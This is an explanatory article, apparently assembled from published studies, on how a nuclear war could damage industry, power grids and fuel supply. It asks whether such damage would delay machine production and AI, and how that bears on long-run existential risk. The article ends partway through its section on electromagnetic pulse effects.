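# Nuclear war, industrial collapse and long-run existential risk

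## What the question is and the terms it uses

A nuclear war is a war in which states use nuclear weapons against each other. Since the 1980s, research on its wider consequences has centred on nuclear winter, the cooling and dimming that would follow if soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere. A nuclear war would also damage industry, which here means power stations, refineries, factories, ports and the trade that connects them. Industry supplies most of the world's food, fuel and medicine. It also makes computer chips and robots, which people might one day use to build mines, power plants and factories that run and reproduce themselves without human labour.

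If a nuclear war caused the industrial system to collapse before anyone had built such machine production, would that production come later or never? And would its delay or permanent loss make humanity's long-run prospects better or worse? Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because a delay could deprive survivors of a way to rebuild and protect themselves, or it could postpone a danger posed by machine production itself.

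Artificial intelligence is relevant to this question because AI systems already do much of the work of writing software, but the chips and electricity they run on still come from plants that people operate. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do every human task at least as well as people), lists ways a war could disrupt this infrastructure. Weapons could destroy data centres, chip plants and the power stations that supply them. A halt to shipping could cut off supplies to the surviving chip plants, and governments could divert the remaining chips to the war effort. The forecast in the title predates much of the recent progress in AI, but the list still applies because it concerns hardware.

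### Extinction, collapse and risk factors

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. An existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, or an event that could cause one. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes of threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to the human species. This wider term can include descendants who are no longer biologically human. It also makes it harder to say whether extinction would have occurred if machines outlived every person, so "human extinction", in its literal sense, is the safer term for a question about machines.

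The hardest part of the definition to meet is permanence. Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *Existential Risks* (2002), excluded disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, even a conventional world war, though it added that calling a disaster endurable does not mean it is acceptable. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, "the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is premature.

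Nuclear war bears most directly on two of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, extinction and permanent stagnation. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the most productive technology that is physically feasible. This class includes what he calls unrecovered collapse. Civilizational collapse, the loss of large-scale government, long-distance trade and industry over most of the world, is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it. Bostrom presumes that people would eventually rebuild, even after a global thermonuclear war, and asks anyone who disagrees to explain what would stop them. In the other two classes, civilization reaches maturity in a badly flawed form, or reaches it and later ruins itself. These classes matter for what happens after a recovery, including what kind of society builds advanced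 AI.

A thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows how much permanence matters. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and the survivors' descendants could live here throughout that time. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time for a billion years comes to at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives. The comparison rests on moral assumptions that he states: lives usually have positive value, their value adds up, and it doesn't matter when they occur. A reader who rejects the last assumption will give more weight to the people whom the war itself would kill.

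An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord took the idea from global health, where researchers count deaths by disease but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. One can similarly ask how much existential risk would disappear if there were no great-power war. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) think it unlikely that losing industry would directly cause extinction. They class the loss as a risk factor because it would sharply reduce humanity's ability to coordinate and to use technology against other threats.

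### Capacity and output, delay and prevention

Industrial capacity is the plant, power, transport and skilled labour available for making goods. Industrial output is what people actually make with it. A car factory that no bomb hits still has its presses and paint shop, but it can't make cars if it can't get one small control chip. Output can therefore fall much further than capacity, and this extra loss is called supply-chain amplification. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates for a nuclear war. It estimates that a US-Russia war would cut industrial output by about 58% in each country, including this effect. The distinction also matters for recovery, because production that stopped for lack of a part can restart when the part arrives, while lost capacity has to be rebuilt.

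Delay and prevention differ in a similar way. If a war postponed machine production by ten years, with everything else unchanged, the lost time would be a hundred-millionth of Parfit's billion years, which is close to nothing on Bostrom's way of valuing the future. A delay matters in the long run only if it changes the probability of an existential catastrophe, for example by exposing people to some other danger for longer or by giving them more time to make AI safe. Prevention is a stronger claim. It requires extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a recovered society that never builds such machines, and each of those needs its own argument.

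### How large a war

Two sets of scenarios recur in this subject. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, sets out exchanges of 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Blouin and colleagues modelled the other set, which has two cases. Yields are given in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.

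| Case | Who fights | Warheads | Yield | Where they fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, limited | One state, as a demonstration | 1 | 20 kt | Outside urban areas |
| National Academies, regional | India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 kt | 20 in or near urban areas |
| Blouin and colleagues, regional | India and Pakistan | 170 (85 by each side) | 15 kt | Urban centres |
| National Academies, moderate | United States and China | 400 | 100 to 1,000 kt | 180 in or near urban areas |
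| National Academies, large | United States and Russia | 2,000 | 100 to 1,000 kt | 400 in or near urban areas |
| Blouin and colleagues, large | United States and Russia | 2,030 on the United States, with proportionally similar damage assumed for Russia | 100 to 800 kt | An open-source target list |

A regional war means a war involving roughly 100 to 200 warheads, and a large war means one involving about 2,000 or more. The US-China case falls between the two.

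Scenarios with similar warhead totals can describe very different wars. The two regional cases differ by only 20 warheads, but Blouin and colleagues aim all of theirs at urban centres, while the National Academies put 130 of 150 outside urban areas because they assume that each side would target the other's military forces first. In the large cases, the National Academies' 2,000 warheads are the total for both sides, whereas all 2,030 in the other study land on the United States. An estimate of industrial damage based on one study's scenarios therefore cannot simply be applied to the other's.

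The National Academies calculated their totals by assuming that each side would use about half of its available weapons, as was done in studies from 1975 and 1985. The reasoning is that some warheads would be in reserve or under maintenance, and that leaders would escalate in steps. The committee assigned no probability to any scenario and warned that a real exchange could be more than twice as large or less than half as large.

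Existing arsenals could supply any of these wars. The nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026), a summary of the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired. SIPRI attributes 4,400 of the stockpiled warheads to Russia, 3,700 to the United States, 620 to China, 290 to France, 225 to the United Kingdom, 190 to India, 170 to Pakistan, 90 to Israel and about 60 to North Korea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the stockpiled total rose by roughly 130 in a year, even though the overall inventory shrank slightly as states dismantled old weapons.

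SIPRI counts 4,012 warheads as deployed with missiles and aircraft, of which 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert. The Federation of American Scientists' count, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), has the same overall totals but lists 3,912 warheads as deployed. Kristensen and Korda work on both counts, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the counts were independent.

Launching 2,030 strikes on the United States would take more warheads than the 1,796 Russia now has deployed, but fewer than half of its stockpile. The National Academies' US-China case assumes a Chinese arsenal of 500 warheads, which is already out of date. Their large case relies on New START, a treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and expired in February 2026.

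### From the detonations to the long run

Seven links connect a war to humanity's long-run prospects, and the evidence changes character along the way.

1. Direct damage. Blast and fire destroy plant and kill the people who run it. This link has the best data. Blouin and colleagues used historical records and fire modelling to relate a weapon's yield to the radius it destroys, then applied that relation to mapped industrial sites. The large unknown is what the attacker would aim at.

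2. Amplification. Undamaged plants stop for want of inputs. Blouin and colleagues fitted a curve to seven historical disruptions, which is a small sample for losses on the scale of a large war. There is theory as well. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on the short-run loss: the percentage fall in output of the damaged good, multiplied by the value of all final goods that use it directly or indirectly. If a strike halves the supply of a cheap valve, and final goods worth $40 billion depend on that valve somewhere in their making, the loss can reach $20 billion. Buying from several suppliers would normally keep the loss below the bound. Loops in the network, as when steel mills need power and power stations need steel, can push it back up.

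3. Loss of power and fuel. Without electricity even an intact and fully stocked factory stops. The evidence comes from engineering and from past blackouts and attacks on grids. It is thinnest for the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of fields from a detonation above the atmosphere. An earlier abstract of the study by Blouin and colleagues called its effects on industry "poorly understood".

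4. Losses abroad. Countries that no weapon hits lose suppliers, customers, credit and food imports. Trade data and past crises give some guidance, but NTI's *Global Nuclear Effects*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that the only two cases of nuclear use are eighty years old. The National Academies conclude that researchers lack the data and models to tie a given war to precise social outcomes.

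5. Recovery. The evidence is historical analogy. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their populations in about ten years, and Germany and Japan rebuilt strongly after 1945. *End time economics*, an essay by one of Blouin's co-authors, doubts that these cases are a safe guide, because the largest weapons now in service are so much more powerful. For recovery from a collapse of industry worldwide there is no modern case at all.

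6. AI and robots. Engineers know a good deal about what chip plants and data centres need today. How long a war would set them back, and whether a rebuilt economy would take the same path, is a matter of forecasting. Denkenberger and colleagues judge that losing industrial civilization would significantly delay artificial general intelligence.

7. Long-run risk. Whether the delay makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely is almost wholly a matter of argument and expert judgement. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical, and that they relied heavily on subjective judgement.

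Denkenberger and colleagues also show how much estimates at this end of the chain can vary with the inputs. They asked whether spending on preparation for a loss of industry would do more for the long-term future than spending on making advanced AI safe. With inputs drawn partly from a poll of participants at an Effective Altruism conference, their model gave about 88% confidence that the 30 millionth dollar was better spent on preparation. With one author's own inputs, it gave about 50%. Denkenberger is also an author of the industrial-damage study, so the estimates at the two ends of the chain do not come from wholly independent groups.

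The National Academies find that climate dynamics are relatively well understood, while the choice of war scenario, the behaviour of fires and the response of society are understood much less well. They also find that uncertainty compounds from one stage to the next. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the seven links, and treats them as independent, should be only about 21% sure of a conclusion that needs all seven.

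However, a shaky chain does not prove that the risk is small. Bostrom argues that when an analysis arrives at a tiny probability, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. For example, a study might put the chance of extinction after a war at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the study is badly flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction if it is, the possible flaw alone contributes ten times the risk that the study reported.

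## How much industry the weapons destroy and how far output falls

Blouin and colleagues reach their estimate in three steps. They work out how large an area each weapon would destroy, find the industrial sites inside those areas, and then use past disasters to convert that lost capacity into lost output. Most of the uncertainty comes from the third step. They released the study as a preprint, before peer review, in late 2024 and have since revised it. Blouin (2024) published the code for the first version in *Industrial disruption following nuclear war*, so other researchers can rerun it and change its assumptions.

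### From warheads to destroyed plants

The first step needs a formula that links a weapon's yield to the radius it destroys. Formulas of this kind usually take the form

R = k × Y<sup>β</sup>

where R is the radius, Y is the yield, k is a constant, and β sets how quickly the radius grows as weapons get larger. For blast alone β is one third, because the distance at which the pressure wave reaches a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield. For heat the exponent is higher. Heat spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so in perfectly clear air β for starting fires would be one half, and haze brings it down somewhat.

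The choice of β matters a good deal for a large war. An 800-kiloton warhead has about 53 times the yield of a 15-kiloton one, and it destroys about 14 times the area if β is one third, or 53 times if β is one half. The fire modelling by Blouin and colleagues matters because a study that counted only blast could understate the damage from the largest weapons in a city that burns.

Under blast scaling, many small warheads cover a larger area than a few large ones with the same total yield. Analysts allow for this by counting in equivalent megatons. Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* explains that this unit gives small warheads extra weight because they are relatively more destructive. In the India-Pakistan case, each side's 85 warheads have a total yield of about 1.3 megatons, which is less than that of two 800-kiloton warheads, but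 by blast scaling they cover as much area as six 800-kiloton warheads.

In the second step, Blouin and colleagues combined these radii with the locations of industrial sites in OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers maintain, to calculate the share of a country's industrial infrastructure that the weapons would destroy.

Volunteers have mapped some countries much more fully than others. The gaps have little effect on the estimate if the missing sites are in the same sorts of places as the mapped ones. But if mappers have covered cities better than the countryside, the map will overstate the share of industry near urban targets. That error would matter most for India and Pakistan, where every warhead falls on an urban centre. A site's outline also reveals little about what the site makes, and a warehouse can take up more ground than a country's only plant for making an essential medicine.

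### From destroyed plants to lost output

The third step rests on seven historical disruptions. For each one, Blouin and colleagues compared the share of infrastructure lost with the fall in output, and they fitted a power law to the results:

L = a × D<sup>b</sup>

Here D is the share of infrastructure destroyed, L is the share of output lost, and a and b are fitted constants. If both a and b were 1, losing a tenth of infrastructure would cut output by a tenth. If b is below 1, small losses of infrastructure cause disproportionately large losses of output. *End time economics* reports that the cases run from major hurricanes to the Second World War, and that the chart of the relationship drew on both historical and modelling studies.

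In the revised study, the India-Pakistan war cuts industrial output by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan. Each side fires the same number and size of weapons, but India has far more industry, so the weapons hit a smaller share of it. In the US-Russia war, the 58% loss in each country lowers world industrial output by at least 20%, including losses that spread through trade. The 58% figure for Russia is an assumption.

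The first version reported its main result for the world as a whole. A US-Russia war would destroy about 3% of global industrial capacity, and global output would fall by 24% according to *End time economics*, or 25% according to the earlier abstract by Blouin and colleagues. The 3% and 24% figures give a rough value for the exponent b. If losing all capacity means losing all output, then a is 1 and 0.24 = 0.03<sup>b</sup>, so b = ln 0.24 ÷ ln 0.03, or about 0.41. With that exponent, a 1% loss of capacity cuts output by 0.01<sup>0.41</sup>, or about 15%. Losing a second 1% adds only about five percentage points, for a total fall of 20%.

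The exponent of 0.41 was calculated from the first version's published figures. The exponent in the revised study may be higher, judging by its results for India and Pakistan. Pakistan loses 4.4 times as large a share of its output as India. If equal arsenals destroy equal amounts of industry, and India has ten times as much industry as Pakistan (roughly the ratio of the two economies), then Pakistan loses ten times as large a share of its capacity. Solving 10<sup>b</sup> = 4.4 gives an exponent b of about 0.64. This estimate is cruder than the first, because industry is denser in some cities than in others. The table uses both exponents to show how much depends on the choice.

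| Capacity destroyed | Output lost if b = 0.41 | Output lost if b = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 5% |
| 3% | 24% | 11% |
| 10% | 39% | 23% |
| 50% | 75% | 64% |

At the top of the table, the lower exponent is hard to believe. A very large industrial fire can destroy a ten-thousandth of a big country's plant without cutting national output by the 2% that this exponent implies. The 2011 earthquake in Japan is a slightly better test. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, by the economists Matthew Elliott and Matthew Jackson, cites an analysis by Carvalho and colleagues in which damage within the stricken area took less than 0.1 percentage points off Japan's economic growth, while the full effect was about 0.47 points. Supply chains thus multiplied the loss by at least about five. The curve would multiply a loss of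 0.1% by 59 with the lower exponent and by 12 with the higher one. The comparison is loose, because a year's growth averages weeks of stoppage with months of catching up and covers the whole economy, not just industry. Even so, it suggests that the curve is too steep for small shocks.

At the bottom of the table, the formula probably understates the loss instead. With either exponent, it predicts that half the plant would still produce at least a quarter of the old output. The formula has no threshold at which the grid fails or a government stops functioning, and past such a threshold output could fall close to zero while many factories still stood. The prediction also depends on the constant a. If the fit gave an a of 1.2 with an exponent of 0.41, the curve would predict a loss of more than 100% once the weapons had destroyed more than about 64% of capacity.

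The estimates for the two wars lie between these extremes, where the curve would be useful, but they also depend on what counts as a single economy. Suppose that the United States and Russia held a fifth of the world's industrial capacity and that a war destroyed 3% of the world total, all of it in those two countries. Treating the world as one economy, with an exponent of 0.41, gives the 24% loss of output. Treating only the two countries as one economy gives a 46% loss of their output from a 15% loss of their capacity. That is only about 9% of world output, and any further loss has to come from effects on their trading partners. Neither choice is clearly right, because some supply chains span the world and others stay within a region.

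The revised study gives national results first and adds trade afterwards, which makes this second stage visible. American and Russian losses of 58% could account for a 20% fall in world output only if the two countries made about 34% of the world's industrial goods. They make much less than that, so a substantial part of the global fall must come from the trade estimate. Working backwards, a 58% loss of output implies that each country loses about 26% of its capacity with the lower exponent and 43% with the higher one. Either loss is probably too large to fit the first version's figure of 3% of world capacity, so that figure should not be combined with the revised national results.

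The choice of scenario also affects the estimated fall in output, though less than one might expect. The National Academies set out a regional war of 150 warheads. If only 20 of them fell in or near urban areas, ten from each side, and only urban strikes damaged industry, the war would destroy about one eighth as much capacity as the one modelled by Blouin and colleagues. With an exponent of 0.41, output would still fall by about 9% in Pakistan and 2% in India. The curvature that makes small losses of capacity appear to cause large falls in output also makes the results insensitive to the number of warheads.

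### Why undamaged factories stop

Economists often estimate knock-on losses with an input-output model, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other. *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (2026) applies one to power failures. The fall in output is

Δx = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup> Δf

where Δf is the fall in what households and governments buy, A is the table of purchases per dollar of output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. With a single industry that spends 50 cents on inputs for every dollar it produces, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. Each dollar of lost sales removes a dollar of output from the industry itself, 50 cents from its suppliers, 25 cents from their suppliers, and so on.

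A model like this cannot reproduce the curve that Blouin and colleagues fitted. It is linear, so doubling the shock always doubles the damage. It also traces losses from customers who stop buying to suppliers who lose their orders, but after an attack on industry the more pressing losses are those of customers who cannot get parts because a supplier has been destroyed.

Elliott and Jackson model how losses spread from suppliers to their customers. They assume that each production process needs fixed amounts of labour and of each input per unit of output. When an input runs short, its makers ration it among their existing customers in proportion to what each used to receive. A car maker who receives 95% of the usual number of steering wheels can build only 95% of the usual number of cars, even with extra workers or steel.

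Their example of computer chips shows how much this can add to a loss. Suppose the supply of integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion a year, falls by 5%. If everyone can adjust, chips become about 5% more expensive to make and the economy is worse off by 5% of what it spent on them, or $25 billion. This follows from a result the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, that a small percentage change in an industry's productivity changes GDP by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If nobody can adjust, a 5% shortage of chips stops the production of 5% of everything that contains a chip or relies on one somewhere in its making. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion.

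Electricity is the starkest case. Elliott and Jackson quote Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who argued that a blackout would obviously reduce output by much more than the long-run reasoning implies. He said some economists would reason that because electricity is about 4% of the economy, losing 80% of it could reduce output by no more than about 3%.

In this theory, recipes are fixed, so the scarcest input limits output and the fall in output depends on how evenly the damage is spread. Suppose every final good needs the same ten inputs, and each input accounts for a tenth of industrial capacity. If a war destroys 3% of the capacity for each input, output falls by 3%. If it destroys 30% of the capacity for one input and leaves the other nine untouched, total capacity again falls by 3%, but output falls by 30%. A 3% loss of capacity can therefore reduce output by 24%, but it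 can also reduce it by only 3%. The power-law curve of Blouin and colleagues depends only on the total capacity lost, so it gives the same result for both wars.

Warheads damage some places far more than others. Because industries cluster, the damage would probably also be uneven across products, which makes amplification more likely. But the seven historical cases had their own patterns of damage, from the track of a storm to years of bombing, and there is no strong reason to think that their average pattern matches that of a nuclear target list.

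The short-run loss equals the bound when a shock hits every maker of a good and the industries that use it have no alternative recipe. Elliott and Jackson find that cheaper transport weakens the protection of having several suppliers. As shipping costs fall, production of each good moves to the places that make it most cheaply. This leaves fewer places where something can go wrong, but each failure does more harm. They also find that the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of inputs in a supply chain if each input has the same small, independent chance of failing. In a nuclear war the failures would not be independent, because many inputs would fail in the same hour. Adding up the bounds for each damaged good would then overstate the total loss, because a car that lacks two parts would be counted twice.

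### How the loss changes over time

A power law gives the same loss of output for a given loss of capacity in the first month as in the third year. In the network model, the same shock has four different effects, depending on how much people have had time to adjust.

| Horizon | What people can change |
|---|---|
| Short run | Nothing: suppliers, prices, workers and recipes stay as they were |
| Medium run | Suppliers and prices |
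| Long run | Suppliers, prices and where people work |
| Very long run | All of these, and the technology itself |

In the medium run, rising prices move scarce inputs to the uses that people value most. If the least valuable uses of chips take 5% of the supply but account for only 1% of the value of final goods, giving up those uses reduces the $250 billion loss to $50 billion. The 1% is invented, but the principle is general. Rationing in proportion, as existing contracts tend to do, wastes some of the remaining supply on less valuable uses. An emergency government that could identify the most important users and direct parts to them might get some of the benefit of rising prices without waiting for markets to work.

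Elliott and Jackson give some evidence on how long each stage lasts. They write that a small change to a production line can take months and a larger one years, and that firms soon run through their stocks. They cite Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that over three months inputs behave as complements, meaning that a lack of one makes the others less useful, but also Carvalho and colleagues, who found that over a year inputs behave as weak substitutes. The effects of the Japanese earthquake had diminished after a year, though slowly.

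A model can represent rerouting separately from the initial disruption. *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (2026) uses one parameter for the severity of the disruption and another for how far gas suppliers reallocate their shipments. It traces the losses along chains of up to three links to endpoints such as electronics in Taiwan. Changing the second parameter while holding the first fixed separates the damage done by the original shock from the damage that better allocation could avoid. Blouin and colleagues' single curve cannot separate the two, because every historical case already includes whatever rerouting people managed at the time.

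The idea that losses shrink as people find new suppliers seems reasonable for a regional war, outside the two countries fighting, but less so for a large war. Rerouting needs suppliers with spare capacity and a way to ship the goods, and the United States and Russia are themselves the two largest producers of natural gas. Workers can't move to a new industry if they are dead or looking for food. Elliott and Jackson also model a single shock to an economy in equilibrium, but a war that continued, or that cut harvests a year later, would add new shocks before people had adjusted to the first.

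### A single detonation

The smallest case is one weapon used on one city. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on the harm weapons cause, published a briefing paper on this case in 2015. The paper draws general points from research on natural disasters and violent events instead of modelling a particular scenario, and it cautions that the full cost would be hard to gauge.

*End time economics* reports that a 100-kiloton weapon could plausibly kill or injure around 300,000 people. The paper treats this as a low-yield weapon, although it is nearly seven times as powerful as the 15-kiloton weapons in the India-Pakistan case. A single explosion could disrupt a key sector of a national economy, because firms in the same trade often gather in one region. Surrounding regions also rely on cities for administration, transport links and schools. Rebuilding and decades of extra healthcare would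 strain public finances, and recovery would be uncertain even with outside help.

*The economic impacts of a nuclear weapon detonation*, a summary by Article 36, argues that many economies are more vulnerable now than they were in 1945 because more people live in cities, countries depend more on one another, and most infrastructure needs electricity and electronics. Article 36 campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere. The network theory supports its argument on clustering and dependence. Neither source gives a figure for the loss of output. The curve would give one, but it would mean little. In the table, destroying 0.1% of a country's capacity reduces output by either 1.2% or 5.9%, and the actual fall would depend mostly on which city the weapon hit.

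Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing partner, had earlier divided the costs into three groups in *Impact of a nuclear weapon detonation on infrastructure and the economy* (Moyes, 2014). Destruction costs include deaths, damaged property and the emergency response. Disruption costs arise when infrastructure fails in sequence and supply chains break. Reaction costs come from what governments and markets do next. Blouin and colleagues cover property damage and broken supply chains. Their historical cases also include some reactions, but nobody has observed how investors or governments would react to a nuclear attack today. After a single detonation, reactions could well cost more than the other two groups combined.

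### How much weight the estimates can bear

Seven cases are very few for fitting a curve with two constants. One unusual case could shift the exponent noticeably, and the table shows that raising it from 0.41 to 0.64 cuts the predicted loss from a 1% shock by two thirds. If some of the points come from models, as they did in the chart for the earlier version, part of the curve reflects what other modellers assumed about supply chains.

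A curve fitted to cases such as hurricanes and the Second World War may understate the output lost in a nuclear attack. After a hurricane, the rest of the country sends repair crews, fuel and money, and output in the affected area can begin to recover within weeks. During the war, governments kept factories running under bombing for years by commandeering labour and materials. A country hit by 2,030 warheads in a short period might have neither outside help nor a government able to do this. The curve could also err in the other direction. Some of the wartime fall in output may have come from blockade, conscription or defeat, and attributing those losses to destroyed plant would overstate the effect of destruction.

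The 58% loss assumed for Russia is a placeholder with little evidence behind it. The two countries differ in industry and geography, and different weapons would hit them. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined attacks on the Soviet Union separately and attributed differences in Soviet deaths to asymmetries that included weapon yields. The assumption matters little for the world total. If Russia makes about 3% of the world's industrial goods, replacing its 58% loss with 40% or 80% changes the direct effect on world output by less than one percentage point.

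Blouin and colleagues name three omitted factors that would make the disruption substantially worse: financial contagion, HEMP attacks, and escalation to other NATO states. Omitting escalation matters a lot for a US-Russia war, because NATO's European members have much of the world's advanced manufacturing and are bound by treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. NTI has called for an urgent reassessment of the economic effects of nuclear use on similar grounds, citing decades of globalisation and financial integration. These omissions are why the world figure is "at least 20%". But 20% is not a strict minimum, because a smaller war, or a curve less steep than the fitted one, would give a lower number.

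*The Effects of Nuclear War* (OTA, 1979) concludes that the effects nobody can calculate in advance are at least as important as those that analysts try to quantify. For example, the report describes how a continuing war, or the threat of one, might divert surviving factories and materials to military production. If two countries each kept 42% of their industrial output after an attack, and only one used it to make weapons, that country would have much less fuel, fertiliser and medicine for its survivors than the other.

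## Loss of electricity and fuel

A nuclear explosion can stop a factory hundreds of kilometres away within seconds by cutting off its power. Grid operators have to match generation to demand from moment to moment. If a power station or a substation (a site where transformers raise or lower the voltage) suddenly goes offline, automatic switches cut off other lines and generators to protect them, and the blackout can spread far beyond the damaged area. Most of the loss is in output rather than capacity, but a long blackout also destroys some capacity. If an aluminium smelter has no power for more than a few hours, for example, the metal freezes in its cells and workers have to dig it out before the plant can run again.

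Blouin and colleagues left HEMP out of their output estimates. It could cause blackouts like these across regions that no warhead hits.

### How a blackout blocks its own repair

Restarting a grid after a blackout takes fuel, parts and communications, and each of these needs electricity. Some of the compressors that move gas through pipelines to power stations run on electric motors. Refineries make the diesel for repair trucks and emergency generators, but their pumps and controls need power. Engineers coordinate a restart by phone and data link, but the batteries at a mobile phone mast usually last only hours. Replacement parts come by road or rail from factories that may have lost power too.

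Denkenberger and colleagues describe this loop in a hypothetical pandemic that keeps utility staff at home. Small blackouts go unrepaired until power stations shut down, and there are too few staff to restart them. Phones, the internet, water supply, and oil and gas extraction then fail, and so does the transport that would have brought parts to the grid. Some of these failures happen within 24 hours and others take days or months. A war would start the sequence differently, but the later steps would be much the same.

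Fuel stocks give engineers time to restore electricity before the services they rely on fail. Suppose a water company has enough diesel for ten days. If engineers restore the grid on the eighth day, its customers may notice little, but if the repair takes twelve days, the pumps stop and the repair crews lose their own water supply. A small delay in repair can therefore cause a much larger loss. Some power stations, including many hydroelectric dams, can also start without outside electricity, and engineers use them to bring back the rest of the grid one section at a time. A region with several such stations and the lines to connect them could recover from a blackout much faster than a region without them.

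The fuel supply is vulnerable at refineries, because there are few of them and most vehicles depend on the fuel they make. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study included a small war in which the United States and the Soviet Union each fired ten missiles at the other's oil refineries. It estimated that the United States would lose about 64% of its refining capacity and the Soviet Union about 73%. The study predicted years of great economic hardship in both countries, with particular problems for Soviet farming.

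An attack of that kind leaves most people alive and still in need of fuel. After the study's much larger attack on military and economic targets, far fewer people would be left to share the surviving stocks. *The Effects of Nuclear War* suggests that medicine would probably be the only essential commodity in desperately short supply at first, but that restoring production would be much harder than finding stocks. The smaller attack could therefore cause the worse fuel shortage in the first weeks, even though the larger one would do far more lasting harm.

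Much would also depend on how fuel was rationed. With 36% of refining capacity left and no imports, rationing fuel equally would cut the supply to every farm and truck by nearly two thirds. A government that stopped most private driving could protect the supply for farms, freight and emergency generators, although refineries can switch only part of their output from petrol to diesel.

### What a high-altitude burst does

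A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere produces a sudden electromagnetic pulse, because its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The expanding fireball then disturbs the Earth's magnetic field for some minutes. The explosion causes no blast damage on the ground. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Horton (2019) described the three phases into which engineers divide these effects. He manages research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit whose members supply about 90% of US electricity.

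| Phase | Strength on the ground | Timing | Main effect on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Peaks within billionths of a second | Can damage protective relays, control systems, communications, insulators and unprotected transformers |
| E2 | About 100 volts per metre | From a millionth to a hundredth of a second | Resembles nearby lightning; engineers expect little damage |
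| E3 | Tens of volts per kilometre | From one second to several minutes | Drives currents through long lines, which can black out a region and overheat large transformers |

E1 and E3 harm different equipment because their fields differ in strength and duration. EPRI's first E3 studies assumed a peak of 24 volts per kilometre. At that strength, a two-metre cable picks up a harmless twentieth of a volt or so, but a 200-kilometre power line running along the field picks up 4,800 volts. This drives a nearly steady current through the line and into the transformers at its ends, which are built for alternating current. The steady current adds to the magnetisation of a transformer's steel core in one direction until, for part of each cycle, the steel can't be magnetised any further. The transformer then distorts the current, heats up, and draws reactive power that the grid needs to maintain its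 voltage. Horton expects the voltage to collapse too quickly for operators to prevent it.

E1 acts on electronics and reaches everything within sight of the burst. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, one detonation could expose about 3 million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States, though the field weakens away from its strongest point. Damage to relays and control systems matters most after a blackout, because without this equipment engineers may be unable to see which parts of the grid still work or to switch them on safely.

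### Why large transformers are slow to replace

High-voltage transformers make up less than 3% of the transformers in the United States but carry 60% to 70% of its electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and a large one can weigh hundreds of tons, so delivery requires special rail wagons or trailers. Replacement takes months to years, according to Denkenberger and colleagues. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that people in the industry see the small number of spares as a potential problem.

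These times assume that manufacturers are operating and have spare capacity. Transformer factories need copper, special steel and electricity, so they depend on the power that their transformers would help restore. If a war destroyed a hundred transformers and the surviving factories could build fifty a year on top of their other orders, the last customer would wait two years, even if a single transformer took less time to build.

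Repairs can go much faster when only one place is damaged. Denkenberger and colleagues describe a 2013 attack that disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation. Repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million, but the rest of the country was still functioning.

### How bad the pulse would be

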